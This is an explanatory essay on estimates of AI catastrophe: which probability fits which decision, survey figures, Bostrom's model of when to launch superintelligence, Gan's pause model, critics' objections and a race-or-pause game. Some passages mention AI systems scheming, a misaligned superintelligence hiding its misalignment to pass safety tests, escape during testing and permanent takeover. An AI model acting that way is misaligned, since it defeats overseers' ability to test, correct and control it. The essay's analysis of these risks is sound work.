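# Which probability of AI catastrophe matters for which decision

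## What a probability of AI catastrophe can be a probability of

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish such estimates, commonly called "p(doom)". The estimates inform decisions such as whether a company should train a stronger model, whether a government should agree to a treaty, and whether a graduate should go into AI safety research. These decisions depend on different probabilities, but people usually quote one number for all of them, and someone who says "20%" may mean any of several.

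Published estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of advanced AI, lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, at under 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton, another of those pioneers, is at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is at 10–25%. The review adds that people mean different things by "doom", and that their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about the path of AI development and how institutions will respond. So some of the spread is disagreement about AI and some comes from people answering different questions, but the list alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

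### Four probabilities and how they connect

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. $B$ is the event that someone builds it, and $C$ is AI catastrophe.

The unconditional probability, $P(C)$, is the overall chance of catastrophe, averaged over whether anyone builds superintelligence and how people respond along the way. If a forecaster expects governments to step in at the last moment, their $P(C)$ already reflects that expectation.

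A conditional probability is the chance of catastrophe given that something else holds. The one that comes up most is $P(C \mid B)$, the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence. The law of total probability ties it to the unconditional figure:

$$P(C) = P(C \mid B)\,P(B) + P(C \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

$P(C)$ adds the risk of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence to the risk if nobody does, with each term weighted by how likely that case is. If only superintelligence could cause an AI catastrophe, the second term would be zero and $P(C)$ would equal $P(C \mid B)$ times $P(B)$, but that is a simplification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that more limited systems can also become hard to control once people deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

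The risk under a policy is the chance of catastrophe if people take a stated course of action. Two such courses are a race, in which rival companies or states develop AI as fast as they can so as not to fall behind, and a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or delay. If the world will follow exactly one of several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, the same law gives

$$P(C) = \sum_i P(C \mid \pi_i)\,P(\pi_i)$$

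Suppose two people both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% under a race and 5% under a slowdown that each side can verify. One thinks the slowdown has a 20% chance of happening and arrives at an overall risk of 41%. The other gives it an 80% chance and arrives at 14%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about politics, since they agree about everything technical.

One wrinkle matters a lot for decisions. Learning that a policy came about is different from bringing it about. Suppose governments would only ever agree to a pause after a frightening accident. Then the futures that contain a pause are mostly futures in which AI turned out to be dangerous, and $P(C \mid \text{pause})$ could be high even if pausing lowers the risk in every one of them. The philosopher Toby Ord draws the same distinction for climate change. Humanity cut its emissions below the business-as-usual path,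 and that action lowered the risk. Scientists also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which made extreme warming look less likely, but there they had only discovered something about the world. A decision-maker needs the causal version, the risk if somebody puts the policy in place. Statisticians write it $P(C \mid do(\pi))$. (The 41% and 14% above assume that the two versions coincide, so that the arrival of a slowdown carries no further news about how dangerous the technology is.)

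Last comes the difference made, the risk if an actor does not act minus the risk if it does:

$$\Delta = P(C \mid do(\text{not act})) - P(C \mid do(\text{act}))$$

$\Delta$ can be small even when $P(C)$ is large. A single researcher may be able to change a high overall risk by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point, while a head of government may be able to change a much lower risk by most of its size.

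### Two people who both say 9%

Two hypothetical people, X and Y, disagree about superintelligence. X thinks it is almost certainly coming and will probably go fine. Y thinks it will probably never arrive but would almost certainly be a disaster if it did. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that AI catastrophe requires superintelligence and that superintelligence without a catastrophe is a good outcome.

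| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | 90% | 10% |
| Catastrophe, if someone does | 10% | 90% |
| Catastrophe overall | 9% | 9% |
| Superintelligence that goes well | 81% | 1% |
| No superintelligence | 10% | 90% |

X and Y would both answer 9% in a survey that asks only for p(doom). But if each ran a company that could build superintelligence next month, X would think building it carried a 10% risk, and Y would think the risk was 90%. Every decision-maker has, at least implicitly, an acceptable-risk threshold, which is the risk at which someone with their values would be indifferent between going ahead and not. If X and Y share a threshold of 20%, X builds and Y refuses. The 9% doesn't affect either choice because it includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, which no longer applies once someone is about to build it.

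A perfect ban would cut the risk by 9 points on either view, but X would be giving up a much larger chance of a good outcome than Y, 81% compared with 1%. For X, that is nine chances of something good for every chance of catastrophe avoided, while for Y the ratio is reversed. X might still want the ban if the catastrophe seemed more than nine times as bad as the benefit seemed good, but X and Y would need very different values to agree on it.

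Weaker measures also have different benefits for X and Y. A treaty that lowers the chance of anyone building superintelligence by 10 percentage points removes 1 point of overall risk for X ($0.10 \times 0.10$) and all 9 points for Y. A safety technique that lowers the risk from a built superintelligence by 10 points removes 9 points for X and 1 for Y. But a measure that halves either factor halves the product, so it removes 4.5 points for both. If we know what fraction of the total risk a measure removes, we can work out its benefit from the total alone, but few measures are described that way.

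### What published estimates are estimates of

Real estimates differ in the event they describe, in the time they allow for it, and in what they take as given.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints that people often treat as one. The first is the death of every human. The second is irreversible civilizational collapse, in which humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable future. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes and any realistic way to regain it, possibly while living in material comfort. AI catastrophe as defined above includes the first and third, but it includes a collapse only if people also permanently lose control. Since extinction is only one form of AI catastrophe, nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks an AI takeover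 is likely but expects the AI to leave people alive could honestly answer "5%" when asked about extinction and "50%" when asked about AI catastrophe.

Forecasters often choose events that are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction). The survey's main question concerned a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This event is broader than AI catastrophe in one respect, because an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a billion people would count even if humanity recovered completely. It is also narrower, because it excludes a bloodless, permanent seizure of power by AI systems. The survey also included a question about a much smaller harm, an AI-driven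 event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, so a headline reporting a "62% chance of an AI disaster" would need to specify which event it meant.

The time horizon matters nearly as much. Assuming rapid progress in AI by 2030, the median expert in that survey put the probability of the 10%-of-humanity catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Only the date differs between these estimates, and the probability grows tenfold from the first to the last. Many quoted p(doom) figures don't specify a date.

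The experts' figures also depended on the condition. With slow progress by 2030, they fell to 0.08%, 1% and 2%, so the estimated risk by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Under Ord's distinction, the gap of 8 points does not measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because the forecasters were comparing two kinds of world, not estimating what would happen if somebody turned one into the other. In the survey's slow world, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and progress might be slow because the technology proved difficult or because regulators intervened.

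A survey at Harvard in March 2026 comes closer to measuring a risk under a policy. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. They reused a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but told respondents to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents picked from ranges, so the rise in the median is a single step on the scale. The AI researchers, who were not given the extra instruction,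 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Kestin and Soares say that the added instruction may have raised the answers, but that the gap may also reflect the audience's decision to attend a talk with an alarming title and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. An experiment that gave each wording to a random half of the same audience would show how much the instruction matters, but their survey was not designed to do that. The instruction specifies what governments do but not whether superintelligence ever arrives, so the answers estimate the risk under a policy of non-intervention, not $P(C \mid B)$.

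*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, another of the institute's 2026 reports, gives an estimate of $P(B)$ or something near it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the institute's panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

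| Kind of probability | Source | Event | By when | Taken as given | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That someone builds it | Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2100 | Nothing | 80% |
| Unconditional | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, listing Hinton | "Doom" | Not stated | Nothing stated | 10–20% |
| Conditional on capability | Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |
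| Under a policy | Kestin and Soares | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | Companies largely unimpeded | 50%, then 70% |

Multiplying down the last column, say 80% by 10% to get 8%, does not give a valid unconditional risk. Under the law of total probability, the two figures would have to share a condition, but the 80% is about AGI at any time this century and the 10% assumes rapid progress by 2030. They are also medians across a group, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. The calculation is safe only when one person supplies both numbers for the same event.

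Conditions also get dropped when people repeat figures. According to *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's position, MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. That claim is compatible with any view about whether someone will. The book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has the condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reviewer in Lawfare who called its thesis unproven because the risk depends on open questions was disputing $P(C \mid B)$. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky at "over 95%" with no condition. If that figure is read as unconditional, it leaves under 5% for all the ways of escaping catastrophe combined, including a worldwide ban.

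### How to word the question

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky himself complained that people trade p(doom) figures like astrological signs. His first objection was that people should want to know the risk conditional on an action. He added that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how things work (as X and Y do), and that most people lack the calibration training to give such a number meaningfully.

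The post then suggests that people at least separate the risk all things considered from the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". Its reasoning is that a single figure blends two different subjects, how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it.

One commenter objected that developers will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist by then, not with present ones. Much of the disagreement is about whether those later techniques will be good enough, so an estimate that assumes present techniques could drastically overstate the risk on the current path. The commenter also warned that one person would quote the estimate as an answer to the question as worded, and someone else would repeat it as a forecast.

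The question is still useful, even though the objection is right about forecasting. Someone might put the risk at 80% with today's methods and at 30% with the methods she expects developers to have in ten years. The 80% applies to a company that could build superintelligence now. The 30% applies to the path she expects, assuming someone does build it. The 50-point difference depends on her prediction about ten years of safety research, and she would have to reduce it if she came to expect superintelligence in three years. Most of the confusion would disappear if people asking the question specified which methods they meant.

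Yudkowsky proposed replacing the number with a different question, which asks people to name the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they believe would keep humanity from going extinct. Such a question is useful because people have to say what they think the problem is. Two people who both answer "a worldwide halt, enforced by treaty" probably have more similar worldviews than two people who both give a probability of 30%.

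The most common complaint in the replies was that every policy leaves some risk of extinction, and the question set no tolerable level. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that left a 50% chance of extinction, or 10%, or 1%, or none. One suggestion was to reduce the risk from AI to about the background risk of nuclear war. Another participant recalled Yudkowsky setting a much looser limit, saying he would take any solution that left a risk of 50% or less, but could not find the source. Others asked whose policy the question was about, since a United Nations treaty and the plans of a single charitable funder are hardly comparable.

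One commenter disagreed with all this, comparing the question to asking what it would take to fix a door. The commenter argued that the useful answer is "replace the broken hinge", and that insisting on the probability that a new hinge will work adds effort without adding understanding. That seems fair when people can see what is broken. Another commenter replied that fixing a door is vastly easier than predicting the future, and compared the question instead to someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next 50 years.

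Some participants kept the probabilities and multiplied the conditions. One described working with the chance of a bad outcome given both a mitigation strategy and a set of facts about how AI systems turn out. Such facts might include whether the systems scheme, that is, pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. In symbols, with $s$ standing for the possible facts, the risk under a policy becomes

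$$P(C \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_s P(C \mid do(\pi), s)\,P(s)$$

provided that the policy does not itself change which facts hold. If it does, $P(s)$ has to become $P(s \mid do(\pi))$. This asks more of people than p(doom) does, and few could fill in the table at a party. The same commenter still thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing the risk of an AI takeover.

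## Deciding whether and when to launch superintelligence

Suppose a single decision-maker has a superintelligence ready to launch, nobody else can launch one first, and the only questions are whether and when to launch. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) analyzes this case, counting only the effects on people alive today. He compares launching to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

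Bostrom's P(doom) is the chance that the launch kills everyone. It excludes other AI catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. He notes that the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) could be higher than the thresholds below, because such a system might not kill everyone.

### Now or never

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, or a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, then launching now beats never launching when

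$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The threshold is as high as 97% mostly because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be $1 - 40/60$, or about 33%.

The general version uses yearly mortality before and after a successful launch, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and weights for the quality of life before and after, $q_0$ and $q_1$. With constant mortality, life expectancy is one divided by the yearly rate, so launching now is better when

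$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Each entry is a threshold, the highest risk of catastrophe acceptable to someone who wants to maximize the (quality-adjusted) life expectancy of people now alive. The threshold also depends on what would happen without a launch. If ordinary medicine would have raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years anyway, the 97% falls to 86%. The formula also gives a failed launch a value of zero, which assumes that nothing worse than death could happen. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would be about 49%.

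### How long to wait

A decision-maker who can launch today can usually also launch next year, when the system may be safer. Let the risk start at $p_0$ and fall at a constant proportional rate $r$, so that a launch at time $t$ has risk $p(t) = p_0e^{-rt}$. Expected remaining life is then

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the life people expect to enjoy before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the life expectancy that follows.

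Now consider waiting a little longer, by a fraction of a year $dt$. The risk of a failed launch falls by $rp\,dt$, and each unit of that is worth $1/m_1$ years. People also live through the extra $dt$ itself. Against this, a fraction $m_0\,dt$ of them die before the launch, and each loses a $1-p$ chance of $1/m_1$ years. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{rp}{m_1} + 1 = \frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

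So the rule is to wait until the risk has fallen to $p^*$ and then launch, or to launch at once if it is already lower. Bostrom's Appendix A has the same result, solved for the date:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

When safety work makes no progress, $r$ is zero and $p^*$ is 97%, the now-or-never threshold again. Any progress lowers it. With $m_0 = 1/40$, $m_1 = 1/1400$ and an initial risk of 50%:

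| Rate at which risk falls | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | None |
| 10% a year | 19% | About 9.5 years |
| 50% a year | 4.6% | About 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 9.4 and 3.9 years for the last two rows, because he treats 10% and 50% as the fraction of risk removed over a full year, so that $r = -\ln(1-g)$. One cell of that table also looks like a slip. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, but his formula gives about 31.)

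In the first row, waiting ten years would lower the risk only from 50% to 45%, and about 22% of the people now alive would die in the meantime. In the second row, about 21% die before the launch, which then has a 19% chance of killing the rest. Someone alive today has a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% if the launch happens now, and life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 900.

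Slow progress and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk only a little if progress is slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 9.6 years. An uncomfortable consequence is that a decision-maker who has been waiting because safety research seemed to remove 10% of the risk each year, and then learns that it removes only 1%, has a reason to launch immediately at a risk near 50%.

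The decision depends on the risk of catastrophe if this system is launched and on how fast that risk is falling. The formula doesn't include the chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence, so using the unconditional probability of catastrophe can lead to the wrong decision. X and Y both put that probability at 9%, but X thinks a launch is 10% likely to end in catastrophe, while Y thinks it is 90% likely. Assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk falls by 10% a year. X should launch now, because 10% is already below the 19% threshold, and Y should wait a little over 15 years. If Y put 9% into the formula, Y would launch immediately and have a life expectancy of 140 years instead of the roughly 780 years expected from waiting.

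### What the decision-maker values

Bostrom then changes the assumptions about values. The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume an initial risk of 50%. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
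| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting here means valuing a year of life less only because it comes later. It adds the discount rate $\rho$ to the denominator of the waiting rule, giving $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+\rho+r)$. With $\rho$ at 3%, the 1,400 years after a launch are worth about 33 present years and the 40 years without one are worth about 18, so the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn his basic result. That seems right when safety progress is fast, but for someone who expects slow progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching today to waiting 29 years.

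The better life would be after launch, the stronger the case for launching early, but only up to a point. If the discount rate is 3% and the risk falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is never best when the risk is above about 35%, however good life after launch would be. If that life would be good enough, the chance of reaching it is what matters, and a short wait improves that chance. A large improvement in quality of life can also make discounting favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

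Bostrom models risk aversion with a standard curve on which each additional year is worth somewhat less than the one before. He takes its curvature, 0.26, from studies of health choices. A person with this curve would refuse a coin flip between death and twice their remaining lifespan, but would accept one between death and a little over two and a half times their remaining lifespan. Many people would probably refuse the second gamble too. Without discounting, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the now-or-never threshold only to about 93%, while a curvature of 0.9 would lower it to about 30%. The studies measured how people trade off years within ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about a gamble on 1,400 years.

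People who agree about the risk can still want different launch dates because they have different amounts of time left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to about 50% and would want the launch within a month. Someone with 60 years left would accept only about 14% and would want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait.

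### Pausing once the system exists

The waiting rule assumes steady progress on safety. Bostrom instead expects rapid progress once researchers have the real system, followed by diminishing returns. The early progress is rapid because researchers can probe the system directly and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, safety work on the finished system removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

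If such a system existed today with a risk of 50%, and the third stage ran at 5% a year, the best pause would last 1.3 years and end with a risk of about 26%. Many of the pauses he calculates last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumed progress slows down. The case for a short pause therefore depends on his guess about the burst.

The burst also gives the decision-maker a reason to develop the system quickly. Suppose the system would normally be ten years away, and that safety work until then removes only 5% of the risk a year. Without acceleration, the best plan is to launch after 11.3 years, at a risk of about 16%. If the decision-maker could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, at a risk of about 26%. This plan accepts ten more percentage points of risk to avoid a ten-year delay, during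 which about 22% of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes. Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Waiting would do less harm if fewer people were dying. If anti-ageing treatments brought mortality down to its post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the 1.3-year pause would lengthen to 6.3 years. Bostrom calculates this case but doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to reduce mortality that far without superintelligence. This omission matters because someone who thought it likely would have a reason to wait even before the treatments arrived.

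He also considers a version with tests. The decision-maker doesn't know how risky the system is and starts out treating seven risk levels from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, as equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Ignoring the progress made before the first test, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. Because the results change the estimate, the decision-maker needs a policy of launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones, rather than a launch date fixed in advance.

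In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the decision-maker launches sooner when a system keeps passing its tests. Testing raises expected utility by about 3% in both scenarios.

This reasoning relies on dangerous systems failing the tests more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the estimate at 50%.

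### When during development to pause

In Bostrom's model, all the danger comes at the launch. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, spreads it over the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, whether or not anyone dies. Gan takes the main numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

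Some of the danger in Gan's model comes from having a model of a given strength in operation, and it accumulates every month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A pause stops the steps and gives researchers time, but the current model goes on running. For a short pause, the value of one more month is

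$$v = mA - w,$$

where $A$ is the total hazard still to come, $m$ is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and $w$ is the hazard of running the current model for that month. (A total hazard $H$ corresponds to a probability of $1-e^{-H}$, so 75% is a hazard of about 1.39.) At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, $m$ is 0.086 and $w$ is only 0.002, so a month of pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. By month 15.9 the value is negative, because the current model is dangerous to keep running and there is less hazard left to prevent.

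The table gives Gan's results for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves the computing power it uses for capability research to safety research. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row.

| Safety research with the strongest models | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
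| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Pausing later is clearly better only in the last row, and only by 3 points. This gives little support to Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause at the end. Bostrom assumes a much bigger jump in the productivity of safety research, more than tenfold at first. He also assumes that a finished system does no harm while it waits for launch, so the only deaths during a late pause are from ordinary causes. If the finished system could escape or cause harm during testing, a late pause would be much less attractive.

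Gan mainly studies a regulator who promises both a ceiling on the hazard in any month and a deadline on how late each advance may arrive. The deadline is 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. With no safety knowledge, running the final model would carry about 57 times that hazard. Even if all computing power went to safety, researchers would need at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows to learn enough to meet the ceiling. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could satisfy both limits.

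A single 12-month pause of the kind in the table isn't enough to meet this ceiling. One plan that works is to spend a year on nothing but safety research and then repeat the original development path. Computing power will have quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Both promises hold if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the total risk is 8%. Customers go without the service for 30 months and lose 13% of its value over five years.

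A monthly ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan above does far better only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. Delay doesn't help by itself. One of the rules Gan examines slows development by reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. If the safety research achieved nothing, that rule would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer running dangerous models.

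### Objections to counting life-years

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on counting only existing people. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a very slim chance of immortality. On the 40-year and 1,400-year figures, any chance of success above 3% would have justified the gamble. Bostrom had told an earlier commenter that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He answered the critic that governments give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

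The waiting rule gives a much lower risk threshold for launching if the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival rather than people's own life expectancy. Suppose $m_0$, now the yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity, is 0.1%, and a successful launch ends that danger. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year, the threshold is $0.001/0.101$, or about 1%, instead of 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is 39 years instead of 9.5. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that makes this kind of comparison, and leaves his own analysis from that perspective for later work.

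Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that P(doom) could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same value as one that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. The reader concluded that the first launch must be at least as bad.

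Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that the second deal leaves people with radically unequal outcomes. These are fair reasons to treat the deals differently, but they aren't part of the model. The reader also pointed out that the more complicated versions have the same problem with smaller numbers. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the waiting rule still leads to a launch at a 32% risk of killing everyone. The reader's objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it shows that a gain in average life expectancy can't settle whether a risk is acceptable.

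Häggström argues that the model replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a launch should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a surgical patient can refuse. When another critic made a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the trade-offs, and that who should decide is a separate question. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a company that has done the calculation to launch.

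Häggström's other complaint is about how people will use the paper. Bostrom says he is only working out what follows if existing people alone count. Häggström expects him to fall back on this whenever someone objects that the conclusions are reckless, and calls that a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He worries that policymakers, or AI executives who already want to go fast, will take the bold version literally. The other critic expected people who quote the paper to retreat in the same way to Bostrom's statement that his analysis alone supports no particular policy. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

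Finally, in the basic model, a decision-maker who redid the calculation every year would still launch eventually, so long as the risk fell as expected. One reader asked whether an answer of three years today would still be three years next year, since the people alive then would also have 40 years left on average. But the wait gets shorter as the risk falls. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the wait is 9.5 years at first and 8.5 years a year later, when the risk is 45%. If the risk instead stayed at 50% and the decision-maker kept expecting it to start falling, the wait would be 9.5 years every time, and the launch might never happen.

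The version with risk aversion has a deeper problem, because it can recommend waiting even when the wait adds almost no safety. For an initial risk of 50% and progress of 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 1.9 years, during which the risk falls only to 49.9%. The wait reflects a wish for a couple of secure years before launching, and someone who repeated the calculation 1.9 years later would want a couple more.

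Bostrom notes in another footnote that the launch could be postponed endlessly. People give immediate downsides far more weight than distant ones, so they may delay again each time the launch date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if their preferences were consistent over time, the people in charge could keep postponing if they were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He expects competition would usually prevent endless postponement, and sees a greater risk of it where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

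## Deciding whether to race a rival or pause

Bostrom's decision-maker can wait because nobody else can launch. A state with a rival controls only its own policy, but the risk depends on what both states do. It therefore needs the probability of catastrophe in four cases: both states race, it alone pauses, the rival alone pauses, and both pause.

The rival's behaviour determines which of these to compare. If the rival will race regardless, the state can either race too or pause alone. If the rival will pause regardless, the state can either race alone or pause too. If the rival will copy the state, either both will race or both will pause.

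### A small example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if both states race, 12% if only one pauses and 2% if both pause. A safe win, building superintelligence first without a catastrophe, is worth 1. A safe loss is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if $W$ is 1 and 0.7 if $W$ is 0.3. A catastrophe is worth $-C$ to each state. If both states make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. A state that pauses while its rival races always loses.

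Against a racing rival, pausing alone is better when

$$0.88(1-W) - 0.12C > 0.85\left(1-\tfrac{W}{2}\right) - 0.15C, \quad\text{so}\quad C > 15.2W - 1.$$

If the winner takes all, a state should pause alone only if a catastrophe would cost more than about 14 times what a win is worth. If the winner's advantage is 0.3, about 3.6 times is enough. The same method gives the other comparisons:

| Choice | Risk removed by pausing | Pausing is better if $C$ exceeds ($W=1$) | ($W=0.3$) |
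|---|---|---|---|
| Pause alone against a racing rival | 3 points | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Pause with a rival that is already pausing | 10 points | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Both pause instead of both racing | 13 points | Always better | Always better |

When the winner takes all and $C$ is below 3.9, each state prefers to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 3.9 and 14.2, each state prefers to match the other's choice, so they have a coordination problem. Above 14.2, each should pause even if the other races.

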